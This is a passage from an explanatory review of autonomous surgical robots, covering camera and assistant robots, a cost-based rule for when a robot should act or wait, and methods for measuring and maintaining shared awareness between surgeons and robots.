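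Some of the 21% difference between GRACE and the pedal may be due to practice, because everyone did the pedal trials first and came back two weeks later for the others. GRACE didn't significantly reduce workload compared with the pedal. Pasini and colleagues suggest this was because people using the pedal often put up with a poor view instead of making the effort to move the camera.

Most of the recognition errors occurred at the boundary between two gestures, especially between positioning the needle and pushing it in. The camera changes its behaviour at these boundaries, so this is where it depends most on accurate recognition.

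Roberti, Bombieri and colleagues, in *Semantic-based autonomous context tracking in cognitive robotic surgery*, start from a written description of the operation instead of recorded examples. Their software turns a hospital's text on removing a kidney tumour into a list of steps, each with an instrument, a target and an event that ends it. For example, the camera turns to the tumour once no fat is visible. One operator, who was not a surgeon, performed the task on an artificial kidney five times with each kind of camera control. The software detected each change of step to within about a quarter of a second on average, and the task took about 30 seconds less when the software moved the camera than when the operator did. A version that ignored small corrections saved about eight seconds more. It also recognised the tissues better overall, probably because the picture was steadier.

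A surgeon can read and check the list of steps, which is hard to do with a neural network. But Roberti and colleagues acknowledge that a rigid script might not handle events such as sudden bleeding well. For instance, if blood covered the fat, software that uses the fat's disappearance to detect the end of the step could mark it as finished by mistake.

The newest camera robots use AI models that process both images and language. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining*, trained one on videos of 109 gallbladder removals to choose among twelve camera-handling strategies and pick a direction of movement. They compared it with a junior surgeon holding the camera, in nine trials each on silicone and pig tissue. The robot kept the instrument tip closer to its intended place in the picture, with 35% less error,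 and shook the picture 62% less. It took about 7.7 seconds to bring a new target into place, longer than the junior surgeon took, because a person can anticipate a sudden movement. The operating surgeon could correct the robot by voice during these trials, so the results don't show how well it infers the surgeon's wishes without help.

### An arm that slows down when it is unsure

De Rossi, Minelli and colleagues (2021), in *A First Evaluation of a Multi-Modal Learning System*, built an assistant arm for a standard training exercise. The surgeon uses a da Vinci robot to pick up a coloured ring and bring it to an exchange area, where the arm takes the ring and drops it on the patch of the same colour. A neural network uses the video and the movements of both robots to classify the current action as one of eight, and gives a confidence value for each classification.

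The arm's speed limit is 30 mm per second multiplied by the network's confidence in its answer, so the limit is 27 mm per second at 90% confidence and 15 mm per second at 50%. Software that supervises the network treats an answer as dependable when confidence is above 85%. If confidence stays below that for too long, the arm stops and the surgeon has to enter the next action by hand. If confidence falls to about 12%, the chance of picking the right one of the eight actions at random, the software treats this as a fault.

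The network labelled 93% of video frames correctly in recorded trials, but its predictions were less certain when it controlled the arm. At the start, the da Vinci wrongly reported that its jaws were closed, and the network confused moving to the ring with picking it up. The task went forward only after the researchers dimmed the camera's light. In the training recordings, a person had also moved the assistant arm, and the robot moved it differently. The arm still completed the exchange because it slowed down or waited while the network's predictions were uncertain.

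Slowing the arm when the network's confidence is low gives the surgeon more time to react, but only if that confidence drops when the network is wrong. If the network is wrong with 99% confidence, the arm moves toward the wrong place at almost full speed.

The suturing robot built by Hu and colleagues uses confidence differently. It steers towards a weighted average of two positions:

target = *λ* × robot's target + (1 − *λ*) × surgeon's target.

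The surgeon's target is the robot's estimate of where the surgeon's hand is heading. The weight *λ* is called confidence, but it depends on how reliably the camera has detected the tracking markers. It can be high even when the network has misidentified the gesture and the robot is therefore aiming at the wrong target.

The help was useful even though the recognition was wrong about a third of the time. Seven novices took an average of 653 seconds to make four stitches with the help, compared with 892 with ordinary teleoperation, and held the needle much closer to the correct angle. Wrong guesses probably did little harm because the novices kept partial control and could pull against them.

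### When should the robot act, and when should it wait?

A robot that guesses the surgeon's intention has to decide whether the guess is good enough to act on. A simple rule follows from the harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. Let *p* be the probability that the action is right, *W* the harm from a wrong action, and *D* the harm from waiting when the action would have been right.

If the robot acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it waits, the wait is needless with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pD*. Acting is cheaper when

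(1 − *p*)*W* < *pD*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If a wrong clip is 50 times as bad as a needless pause, then *W* = 50 and *D* = 1, and the robot should place the clip only if it is more than 50/51 (about 98%) sure. The table applies the rule to other actions, using invented values of *W* and *D*.

| Action | *W* | *D* | Act only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-centre the camera | 1 | 1 | 50% |
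| Change the pull on the gallbladder | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Place a clip | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| Cut a duct | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Suck away blood from a sudden bleed | 1 | 5 | 17% |

The last row shows that waiting isn't always the cautious choice. If blood is hiding where the surgeon needs to work, the robot should start suction even on a fairly weak guess.

The rule also works backwards, giving the ratio of harms that a threshold implies. The 85% threshold in the ring exercise would be right if a wrong movement were about 5.7 times as bad as a needless wait. Hu and colleagues accept a gesture at 80%, which corresponds to a ratio of four. Both thresholds seem reasonable for rings and practice stitches, but either would be far too low for a clip.

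Zhou and colleagues' camera robot makes a similar trade-off without calculating probabilities. It ignores light fog on the lens, which tends to clear by itself, but withdraws for cleaning if there is heavy fog or blood. Withdrawing, cleaning and returning takes about 25 seconds, during which the surgeon loses the view of the operation.

If the robot can ask the surgeon, it should act by itself even less often. Suppose asking is half as bad as waiting needlessly, and the surgeon always answers correctly. The robot should then place a clip without asking only if (1 − *p*) × 50 is less than 0.5, which means *p* must be above 99%.

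#### Why the rule needs calibrated confidence

The *p* in the rule is the real probability of being right, but the robot has only the number its software produces. Suppose the software gives a clip a score of 99%, but clips with that score are right 90% of the time. Under the rule, the robot goes ahead because 99% is above 98%. Over 100 such clips, ten are wrong, for a total loss of 500. Waiting every time would have led to a loss of 90. Going ahead therefore leads to more than five times the loss, and a more precise threshold wouldn't help.

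High average accuracy doesn't prevent this. A phase-recognition model could be well calibrated over a whole operation and still be overconfident about clipping, because clipping makes up so little of the video. Its confidence may also become poorly calibrated at a new hospital where it makes more mistakes.

A typical recognition network also has to divide 100% probability among the labels on its list. If the list has no label for "the surgeon has decided to take an X-ray", the network may assign most of the probability to clipping. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) addresses this problem outside surgery, with a simulated robot arm that a person steers from a keyboard. The robot estimates how well the person's commands fit each goal it knows. If none fits well, it asks for demonstrations to learn the missing goal. A surgeon can't stop to give demonstrations,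 but a surgical robot could use the same check to detect when it doesn't know what the surgeon wants, and wait.

Testing calibration at such high levels takes a lot of data. To be 95% sure that fewer than 2% of the robot's high-confidence answers are wrong, testers would need about 150 such answers in a row without an error. The answers should come from separate operations, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, and preferably from the hospital where the robot will work.

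### Would a plain command be better?

A robot that infers what the surgeon wants can make mistakes that it would avoid by waiting to be told. In the abandoned-plan example, a robot that placed clips only on command would not have clipped the common bile duct.

Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* that the right camera movement depends on the surgeon's immediate intentions, which the picture doesn't always reveal. Their camera robot therefore acts on six spoken requests. They tested each request ten times on an artificial abdomen. The robot succeeded every time at focusing on an area, showing an overview and stopping, eight times at finding an instrument tip, eight times at following one, and five times at levelling the horizon.

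Those failures show that a command doesn't remove the need for interpretation. Even when told to level the horizon, the robot had to work out from the picture which way was up, often without a clear reference. Commands also take effort. In the trials by Zhou and colleagues, the robot never misinterpreted an instruction, but surgeons occasionally had to repeat one two or three times. People with the pedal in the GRACE experiment had a clear way to command the camera but often didn't use it. A surgeon trying to control a bleed may have even less attention to spare for telling a robot where to look.

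The act-or-wait rule suggests using inference for some actions and commands for others, depending on how much harm a mistake would do. If the camera moves to the wrong place, the surgeon usually loses a few seconds, so it makes sense to let the robot guess. A clip on the wrong duct is much worse, so the robot should wait for a command. Inference can still help as a check. If the surgeon orders a clip while the software's phase label is still "dissection", the robot can pause and ask for confirmation. When recognition can only delay a clip, a mistaken label wastes a few seconds.

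## How can shared awareness be measured?

Pausing before placing a clip helps only if it makes it more likely that the surgeon and the robot both identify the tube correctly. To test that, researchers need to know what the surgeon believes and what the robot estimates at a given moment. The robot's estimates are fairly easy to record because its software can save them many times a second. Finding out what the surgeon believes is harder, and the best-known methods for doing so come from aviation.

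The National Academies consider awareness easier to measure objectively than shared mental models. In health care, however, the evidence for the available tools is weak. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* (Ghaderi, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies of 15 instruments and could not recommend any as the most suitable.

### Freezing a simulation to ask questions

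Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures how well people understand what is going on in a simulation. Researchers first work out what each role needs to know and turn it into questions. They then freeze the simulation at unpredictable moments, blank the screens, and give each person a minute or two to answer alone. Afterward, they restart the simulation and compare the answers with what was really happening.

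In the gallbladder operation, the questions might be:

- **Perception:** Which structures are exposed?
- **Understanding:** Which of them is the cystic duct?
- **Projection:** What will the robot do next?

Writing good questions to measure awareness takes work. For *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness* (2025), researchers drafted 35 questions, then dropped five after a pilot and three more after experts rated their relevance, leaving 27. A surgical version would need a new set of questions for each type of operation.

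*Shared Situational Awareness within the Hospital Emergency Context*, a 2022 review, found that SAGAT was the most common technique in its field. For example, Coolen, Draaisma and Loeffen (2019) used it in *Measuring situation awareness and team effectiveness in pediatric acute care* to test 24 hospital teams, each with two nurses, a junior doctor and a consultant, on three simulated emergencies in children. They froze each simulation after 10 minutes, before the consultant arrived, and again after 20. Each time, everyone answered multiple-choice questions on a tablet.

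Everyone present agreed on the patient's main problem in 56% of the 72 simulations, but on what to do first in only 28%. In 29%, all four agreed on who was leading, and in 22% the leader didn't know he or she was leading. A surgeon and a robot that can pass control back and forth could also be unclear about which of them is in control. These percentages measure agreement, so a team that agreed on the wrong problem would also count.

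In a 2006 study by Hogan and colleagues, 16 surgeons and trainees answered SAGAT questions during simulated trauma care. Scores differed significantly with level of training, as expected if the test is valid. Cronbach's alpha, which shows whether people who do well on some questions also do well on the others, was 0.76, above the 0.7 that researchers usually accept. Ghaderi and colleagues rate this evidence as very low quality, partly because so few people took part. They also report an alpha of only 0.64 from a larger study of nursing students.

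A low alpha isn't necessarily a fault in a test of awareness, because answers can be uncorrelated and still be worth knowing. A surgeon may know exactly how much blood the patient has lost but not which mode the robot is in.

In a 2021 review, Endsley found that SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in about 86% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that followed the method properly. Endsley invented the technique, but many other research groups ran the studies.

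One objection is that the questions may change what people attend to afterwards. A surgeon who has just had to name the robot's mode will probably keep checking it. Blanking the screens also lowers the scores of people who sensibly leave facts on a display instead of memorising them, like the pilots who marked their landing speeds on the dial. A real operation also can't be frozen while the surgeon answers questions.

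### Asking during the task

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) measures a surgeon's awareness while the task continues and the screens stay on. Researchers ask aloud whether the surgeon is ready for a question. Once the surgeon says yes, they ask something like "Which arm will move next?" and record whether the answer is right and how long it takes. A surgeon who already knows the answer will respond faster than one who has to search the screen. The time the surgeon takes to say "ready" gives a rough idea of how busy he or she is.

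The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which asks questions while the displays stay visible, is fairer to people who rely on those displays, but it can add work. In Endsley's review, SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in six of the 15 studies that checked. None of 11 studies found such harm from the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which pauses the task and hides the displays. SPAM also detected expected differences in 64% of studies, a lower rate than SAGAT's. Because people can postpone a question until a quiet moment, SPAM can miss the busy moments when a surgeon is most likely to lose track of the robot.

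None of the 15 health care instruments that Ghaderi and colleagues reviewed is a version of SPAM. Researchers could make SPAM's questions less intrusive by building them into the work. For example, an anaesthetist who asks "How long until you clip?" gets useful information and tests the surgeon's projection.

### Self-rating

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate their own awareness after a task. In the short version, they give scores from 1 to 7 for how much the situation demanded of their attention (*D*), how much attention they could supply (*S*), and how well they understood the situation (*U*). The overall score is

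*U* − (*D* − *S*).

A surgeon who is about to injure the patient can score higher on self-rated awareness than one who has noticed the difficulty. Suppose two surgeons answer the question "How well did you understand what was happening while the robot prepared to clip?" and also rate demand and supply. Their score is understanding minus demand plus supply. One surgeon has mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct. Because everything seems clear, this surgeon gives 6 for understanding, 3 for demand and 5 for supply, for a score of 8. The other has noticed that the two ducts are hard to tell apart and gives 4, 6 and 5, for a score of 3.

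Self-ratings of awareness are limited because people can't take into account what they don't know they have missed. In a 2020 review, Endsley found that most studies comparing SART, a self-rating scale, with question-based measures showed no significant correlation. Self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. Other self-ratings have similar limits. In the study by Coolen and colleagues, people rated their teamwork about 7 out of 10 whether or not their team had met its goals.

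A self-rating is still useful alongside an objective test because comparing the two can show when a surgeon's confidence is poorly calibrated. A surgeon who is sure of an answer that SAGAT shows to be wrong is unlikely to double-check the robot.

### Observer rating

Trained observers can watch an operation live or on video and score behaviour on a checklist. A typical item would be "Does the surgeon check the position of the clip applier before allowing it to close?" This method interrupts nobody, so it works with real patients. In the review by Ghaderi and colleagues, 16 of the 25 studies took place in real or simulated operating rooms.

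Awareness is usually scored as part of a wider checklist of skills such as leadership and communication. The reliability of these scores varies, and researchers often report it as an intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the people rated. The correlation for awareness was 0.87 on T-NOTECHS, a checklist for trauma teams, but only 0.54 on ANTS-AP, a checklist for anaesthetic assistants. The T-NOTECHS figure comes from a small study with weak methods.

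ICARS is a checklist made for robotic surgery. Its developers tested it on 73 surgeons in a simulated operating room. Its Cronbach's alpha was 0.92, but that figure covers all 28 items, including those unrelated to awareness.

Observers who rate awareness see only behaviour, so a surgeon who silently notices that the robot has the wrong duct may get a lower score than one who talks through every step and misses the error. Observers would be even worse at judging the robot's awareness, since it moves just as smoothly when its registration is wrong.

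### Eye tracking

To measure awareness with an eye tracker, researchers divide the screen into areas, such as the clip applier, the duct and the robot's status display, and record how often and how long the surgeon looks at each. They can then check, for example, whether the surgeon looked at the clip applier in the two seconds before it moved.

An eye tracker runs continuously without interrupting the surgeon, but it mostly captures perception. A surgeon can look straight at the common bile duct and mistake it for the cystic duct. Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed how well bodily signals match direct tests of awareness in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*. Of ten eye-tracking studies that also used SAGAT or a variant, only four found a significant correlation between the eye-tracking measures and the test scores.

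A 2026 pilot trial in Iran, *Virtual reality simulation with eye-tracking feedback versus mannequin-based training for situational awareness*, used eye tracking to give one group of trainees feedback on where they had looked while practising trauma care. Eye tracking is better suited to this than to measuring awareness, which the researchers did with SAGAT, using seven questions on perception, four on understanding and six on projection.

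### Sorting task cards before an operation

Researchers can also test whether team members share a plan before they start. Nakarada-Kordic, Weller and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members*, did this with 20 teams from two hospitals in Auckland. Each team of two surgeons, two nurses, an anaesthetist and an anaesthetic technician was about to carry out two simulated emergency abdominal operations, one for a stab wound and one for a perforated organ.

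Each participant read a short description of the case and then worked alone at a computer with 20 cards, each naming a task such as "make surgical incision" or "confirm estimated blood loss". They put the cards in order and marked each one as mainly the responsibility of surgery, anaesthesia or nursing.

For order, the similarity of two people's answers on a card was

1 − (difference between the two positions) / 19.

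If a surgeon put "inform intensive care unit" third and a nurse put it fourteenth, they scored 1 − 11/19, or 42%. For responsibility, a pair scored 1 if they chose the same group and 0 if they didn't. The researchers averaged these scores over every pair in a team, then over the teams.

Average similarity was 87% for order and 70% for responsibility, but the gap is smaller after adjusting for chance. Two people who placed the cards in random order would score 65% on average, while two who chose randomly among three groups would agree 33% of the time. The teams were therefore 63% of the way from chance to perfect agreement on order and 55% of the way on responsibility.

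Everyone agreed that surgeons make the incision. The largest disagreements were about less clearly assigned tasks:

- **Positioning the patient.** Each group tended to name itself as responsible for checking this, including 90% of surgeons. Similarity was 38% to 39%, barely above chance.
- **Confirming blood loss.** Similarity on responsibility was 39%. Most anaesthetic staff named their own group, while the nurses divided their answers among all three.
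- **Telling intensive care about the stabbed patient.** Most surgeons put this at the start, and most of the others put it in the second half. Similarity on order was 57%, which is worse than chance because the groups disagreed systematically.

If three groups each think they are responsible for checking the patient's position, the check may happen three times, or not at all if each group sees the others nearby and assumes they have already done it.

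The card sort measures how people expect an operation to go. It doesn't test whether they are right, or whether they still agree after the plan changes. Nakarada-Kordic and colleagues note that participants had to choose a single group for each task, so some apparent disagreements may be over tasks that the groups share.

Verhoeff, Janssen and colleagues (2023) partly avoided that problem in *Team- and task-related knowledge in shared mental models in operating room teams*, a Dutch survey that asked people to rank four professions from most to least responsible for each of 23 tasks. They found the same pattern among 106 staff, whose answers agreed on tasks with a clear protocol and varied on the rest. Only about a fifth of the people invited replied, and only 11 respondents were surgeons or trainee surgeons.

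Neither study involved an autonomous robot, but the card sort would be easy to adapt. Researchers could add the robot as another choice and compare people's answers with the list of tasks in its software. If the surgeon assigned "check the registration before drilling" to the robot but the software contained no such step, researchers would learn before the operation that nobody was going to do the check.

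### Scoring a surgeon and a robot together

Researchers could measure shared awareness during a task by pausing it and comparing the surgeon's answers to a set of questions with the robot's data. At each pause, they would save a timestamped copy of the robot's stored state, question the surgeon, and look up the answers to the same questions in the saved copy. They would also need the true answers, which a simulator can supply. No known published study has scored a surgeon and an autonomous surgical robot this way.

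The table shows an invented result for the gallbladder operation. The weights in the last column are explained below.

| Question | True answer | Surgeon | Robot's log | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is holding the gallbladder? | Robot arm | Robot arm | Robot arm | Both right | 1 |
| Is the artery exposed? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both right | 1 |
| How many clips are on? | None | None | None | Both right | 1 |
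| Is anything bleeding? | Yes | Yes | No | Different | 10 |
| Which tube is next to the clip applier? | Common bile duct | Cystic duct | Cystic duct | Same mistake | 20 |
| What phase is this? | Dissection | Dissection | Dissection | Both right | 1 |
| Who controls the clip applier? | Robot | Robot | Robot | Both right | 1 |
| Which mode is the holding arm in? | Constant pull | Hold still | Constant pull | Different | 4 |
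| What is the next step? | X-ray | X-ray | Clipping | Different | 10 |
| Where will the gallbladder go if the arm pulls harder? | Upwards | Upwards | Upwards | Both right | 1 |

Of ten questions, the surgeon and the robot both get six right, make the same mistake on one, and give different answers on three. Their agreement is (6 + 1)/10, or 70%. Their joint accuracy, the share of questions that both get right, is 6/10, or 60%. Agreement is higher because it includes the shared mistake about the duct.

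Separate test scores can't replace this comparison. The surgeon got 80% right and the robot 70%, but with those scores, their joint accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, depending on how many of their mistakes fall on the same questions.

Researchers also need a rule for turning the log into answers. If the software gives a tube a 55% chance of being the cystic duct and a 45% chance of being the common bile duct, recording only "cystic duct" hides a serious doubt. It would be better to record the robot's confidence as well, and to ask the surgeon for a confidence rating. If the log lacks information the robot needs, that should count as a mismatch.

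#### Weighting the questions by danger

If researchers report only the percentage of answers that match, a mistake about the duct counts as much as a mistake about the number of clips. They can instead weight each question by how much harm a mistake could do, then divide the combined weight of the matching answers by the combined weight of all the questions.

The weights in the table add up to 50. The six questions that both got right have a combined weight of 6, and the shared mistake has a weight of 20. Weighted agreement is therefore 26/50, or 52%, and weighted joint accuracy is 6/50, or 12%. The surgeon and the robot were both right on most of the questions, but those questions cover very little of what could hurt the patient.

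Weighting the questions differently would change the score, so surgeons should set the weights before anyone sees the results. A good average can still hide a fatal mistake, so researchers should separately report the answers to the few questions where one error could cause a severe injury.

#### Choosing when to ask

Suppose a surgeon and a robot agree throughout a 40-minute simulation except for four seconds, when the robot closes a clip on the wrong duct. Those four seconds are 1/600 of the simulation, so freezing it at three random moments would catch the disagreement in about one run out of 200. In the other 199, the pair could get a perfect score.

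Researchers should put some freezes just before dangerous actions and others at random, so that a freeze doesn't warn the surgeon of danger. They also have to compare the surgeon's answers with the robot's state at the moment of the freeze. If the software keeps processing images while the surgeon answers, it may correct a mistake before anyone records it.

Researchers can also use a simulator to measure how long the robot was wrong, because the robot's log and the true state are both available throughout. They have the surgeon's answers only from the moments when the simulation was frozen.

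### Formal measures of convergence

Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, tried to measure how much a person's and a robot's models converge as they train. In their task, a person places three screws and a robot drills them. Some people like to place all the screws before any drilling starts, while others want each one drilled as soon as it is placed.

The robot's model lists the possible states of the job and gives the probability that one state will follow another after a given robot action. What happens next depends on the person, so these probabilities contain the robot's expectations about the person. The researchers measured how uncertain those expectations were with a quantity called the entropy rate:

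*H* = −Σₛ *μ*(*s*) Σₛ′ *T*(*s*, *π*(*s*), *s*′) log *T*(*s*, *π*(*s*), *s*′)

Here *s* is the current state, *π*(*s*) is the action the person wants the robot to take in that state, and *T* is the probability that state *s*′ comes next. The inner sum, with the minus sign, gives the uncertainty in one state. The outer sum averages this uncertainty over all states, weighting each by how often it occurs (*μ*).

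Suppose the robot holds tissue and the surgeon then either dissects or rinses. If the robot gives each action a 50% chance, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If it has learned that the surgeon dissects 90% of the time, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. If holding tissue makes up 80% of the work, and the robot's predictions are still 50–50 in the other 20%, the average uncertainty is *H* = 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.58 bits.

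Thirty-six people trained with a virtual robot in one of two ways. In cross-training, the person and the robot repeatedly swapped jobs, and the robot learned from what the person did in each. In the comparison group, the person always placed the screws and rated each robot action as good, neutral or bad, and the robot learned from those ratings using a different algorithm. Among the 28 people who kept the same preferred method throughout, *H* fell significantly further with cross-training. The researchers also asked everyone what the robot should do at each step. An average of 96% of the robot's planned drilling actions matched these answers after cross-training, compared with 75% in the other group.

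*H* measures how sure the robot is, not whether it is right. Suppose a robot has seen surgeons clip the duct immediately after exposing it in 95 of 100 operations. Its uncertainty at that point is only 0.29 bits, even if the surgeon has just decided to take an X-ray. A sudden rise in *H* might be more informative, because it could mean the person has changed plans or made a mistake. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015) discusses using the measure to assess human errors in this way.

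Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, found no clear existing metric for the mismatch between a person's mental model and a robot's abilities, and proposed one for teaching. Their score is the proportion of the robot's learned concepts that the teacher did not mean to teach. In an experiment, 150 people taught a virtual robot a puzzle. Those whose feedback used the score taught it more than those who were told only whether it had learned something, but they were no more likely to say they understood how it learned.

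The formula doesn't count concepts the robot failed to learn, which would matter in surgery. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher tries to teach two concepts and the robot learns one. The paper reports a mismatch of 0.5, but the formula gives 0 because the one concept the robot learned was intended. A robot that was taught "use two clips" and "wait for the surgeon's approval" but learned only the first would also have a mismatch of 0.

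### Measuring awareness in a live operation

No method yet shows continuously what a surgeon understands and expects during a real operation. A hospital could combine the robot's log with eye tracking and find that the surgeon looked at the robot's label for the duct two seconds before the clip closed. These records wouldn't show whether the surgeon read the label, believed it, or was thinking about something else. The surgeon's answers to the robot's requests for permission give some evidence, but a surgeon may approve a request out of habit.

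The true answers are also harder to get in a real operation. Researchers know which tube is which in a simulator, but in a patient the surgeon and the robot may both be wrong without anyone knowing until an X-ray or a complication reveals the mistake. Experts could label the video afterwards, but they would be looking at the same misleading images.

Many experiments with surgical robots measure workload and completion time instead of shared awareness because those data are easy to collect. Neither is a good indicator of awareness. Workload may fall because the robot explains its actions well, or because the surgeon has stopped checking it. Workload can also rise without a clear gain in accuracy, as it did among volunteers who judged X-ray alignments in a mock operating room.

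Completion time can be shorter when the surgeon and robot understand the situation differently. A robot that clips without asking will finish sooner than one that waits for approval, even if it clips the wrong duct. Nikolaidis and Shah did not compare completion times even for their three-screw task, because the times depended largely on each person's preferred order of work.

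## How is shared awareness kept up during an operation?

Nobody can see directly what a surgeon understands during an operation, so teams rely on routines that reveal differences in understanding early. They brief each other, repeat orders aloud, pause before risky steps and announce who has control. Most of the evidence on these routines comes from human teams, including teams that use a da Vinci robot, where the surgeon works at a distance from everyone else. An autonomous robot could take part in many of these routines if its designers gave it useful information to show and a way to receive an answer.

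### Before the first cut

Many hospitals use a version of the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, which has the team stop before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. At the second stop, called the time-out, the team confirms aloud who the patient is, what the operation is and where on the body it will be. The surgeon and anaesthetist also mention any problems they expect.

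The evidence that the surgical safety checklist protects patients is mixed. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths after 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced checklists. Teams may have used the checklist differently, since people can tick every box without listening to each other.

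Kennedy-Metz, Dias and Zenati (2021), in *The Cognitive Relevance of a Formal Pre-incision Time-out in Surgery*, looked for a physical sign that the time-out brings people together. In six heart operations, they measured how much the time between heartbeats varied for the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine. This variation falls when a person is working harder mentally. During the time-out, the averages for the three roles were within 2.5 milliseconds of each other. Later, with the aorta clamped, the surgeons averaged 9.5 milliseconds and the perfusionists 19.

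This is weak evidence of shared awareness, because people can be equally busy while believing different things, and the three roles also showed no significant difference while the team was preparing the patient. But the time-out may be unusual in giving everyone the same task. Kennedy-Metz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a panel of heart-surgery staff rated 12 possible moments for a pause and agreed closely on the importance of only one, the moment immediately before the first cut.

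Robotic operations need extra items in the briefing. Keenan and colleagues recommend going over how the team would convert to open surgery in an emergency, what to do if an instrument malfunctions, and the patient's particular risks. With the gallbladder robot, the team would also have to check its plan. They might confirm which actions it may take without approval, which mode each arm starts in, what makes the robot stop, and who watches it while the surgeon dissects. They should read these settings from the robot's stored plan, because a printed copy could be out of date.

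### What the surgeon can't see from the console

During a da Vinci operation, the surgeon usually sits 2 to 5 metres from the patient, according to Keenan and colleagues. The surgeon has an excellent view inside the body, but Wong and Crowe (2023) report in *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* that the surgeon can't clearly see the operating table, the patient, the robot or the team. They also report that the robot's arms often collide with each other, the assistant or the patient.

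The team also loses the glances and gestures people use at an operating table. In one study that Wong and Crowe describe, nonverbal interaction took up 66% of the time for the surgeon and assistant, who shared the camera picture, but 25% for the surgeon and scrub nurse. Teams make up for this by talking more. *Integration of robotic surgery into routine practice and impacts on communication* cites two small studies in which surgeons and their teams spoke significantly more in robotic than in keyhole surgery, especially about where organs were and how to move instruments. The increase was larger in teams with less experience of robotic surgery.

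More talk gives more chances to mishear. Sutkin, Steele and Brommelsiek (2024), in *Speech communication interference in the robotic operating room*, observed 78 robotic operations over 215 hours to find out how often and why this happens. Simonson, Corpin and Steele (2025), in *Miscommunication associated with flow disruptions in the robotic operating room*, reported up to three miscommunications an hour. The 78 operations averaged about 2 hours 45 minutes, so at that rate an operation of that length could have up to eight.

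Simonson and colleagues watched 75 robotic operations to see which problems occurred together. Messages more often went unanswered when conversations overlapped or machines were loud. Surgeons often leaned out of the console to clear up a message. Surgical residents, nurse anaesthetists and scrub technicians often passed messages on, while medical students often asked for clarification. The observers saw several near misses linked to miscommunication.

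These are correlations between counts taken in the same operations, so a difficult operation could have produced both the noise and the silence. The surgeon leaning out is still a useful sign, because a surgeon who has to look away from the patient's tissue to find out what a colleague said gives up one kind of awareness to gain another. If a robot were working on its own at that moment, there might be nobody watching its instruments.

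Wong and Crowe point out that the console may also reduce distraction from the room, because the surgeon is absorbed in the three-dimensional picture. To improve awareness, they suggest open consoles or placing the console where the surgeon can see the patient, though both also expose the surgeon to more distractions.

### Closed-loop communication

In closed-loop communication, the sender makes sure that the receiver has understood each message. The sender addresses a particular person and makes a specific request. The receiver repeats it back, and the sender confirms or corrects it. If the request was for an action, the receiver also reports when it is done.

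A surgeon might ask the assistant by name to suck away the blood beside the cystic duct. If the assistant repeats "suction beside the common duct", the surgeon can correct the mistake before the instrument moves. Neither of them would notice the mistake if the assistant just said "OK".

Surgeons often leave out information the receiver needs. Wong and Crowe cite a finding that only 47% of requests were complete, and that the team acted significantly faster on the complete ones. Directions like "left" cause confusion because the surgeon and the assistant face different ways. Naming a nearby organ instead avoids this problem.

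Reading back every message would take too long. Suppose a team exchanges 200 messages in an operation and mishears 5% of them. If read-backs reveal nine in ten of these errors, only one of the ten remains. But at three seconds each, 200 read-backs take ten minutes, and the extra speech adds to the noise. A team would do better to save read-backs for messages that could hurt the patient if misheard, such as a change of plan or an order to clip.

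A read-back also doesn't show whether the original message was correct. If the surgeon has mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct, the assistant can repeat the order perfectly without exposing the mistake.

A useful read-back from a robot would come from its stored plan after the update. In the abandoned-plan example, the surgeon decides to take an X-ray before clipping. If the robot's speech software displays "X-ray first" but its planning software never receives the change, the surgeon sees the right words and the robot still clips. A beep would confirm even less, only that the microphone had picked up something. A read-back from the updated plan could be "Next step: X-ray. Clipping locked."

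### Pausing before a step that is hard to undo

A planned pause gives people time to compare what they believe. Gallbladder surgery already has a natural point for one, because surgeons aim for the *critical view of safety* before clipping. To reach it, they clear the tissue around the duct and artery, free the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirm that they can see only two structures entering the gallbladder.

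At that point, the surgeon could name the tube to be clipped before the robot shows its own label. A surgeon who sees the label first may simply agree with it, as many of the radiologists did when the AI suggested the wrong category. If the names differ, clipping is postponed. Both could be wrong even when they match, so the surgeon also needs to check the anatomy.

Wong and Crowe note that stopping to think interrupts the flow of an operation but is also a safety precaution.

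### Showing what the robot is doing, why, and what comes next

Between pauses, the surgeon depends on what the robot displays. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which sorts this information into three levels. The levels correspond to Endsley's perception, understanding and projection. The clip examples below are hypothetical.

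| Level | What the operator learns | Before the robot places a clip |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | The machine's goal, current state and intended action | "Placing first clip on cystic duct" |
| **2** | Its reasons and the limits it is working within | "Duct exposed; 8 mm from common bile duct" |
| **3** | What it predicts, and how uncertain the prediction is | "Jaws close in 4 seconds; 92% confidence in label" |

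A surgeon could catch different errors at each level. The surgeon would see from the first line that the robot was following an old plan, and might see from the second that it had measured the wrong distance. The third would give the surgeon time to react and a reason to look again.

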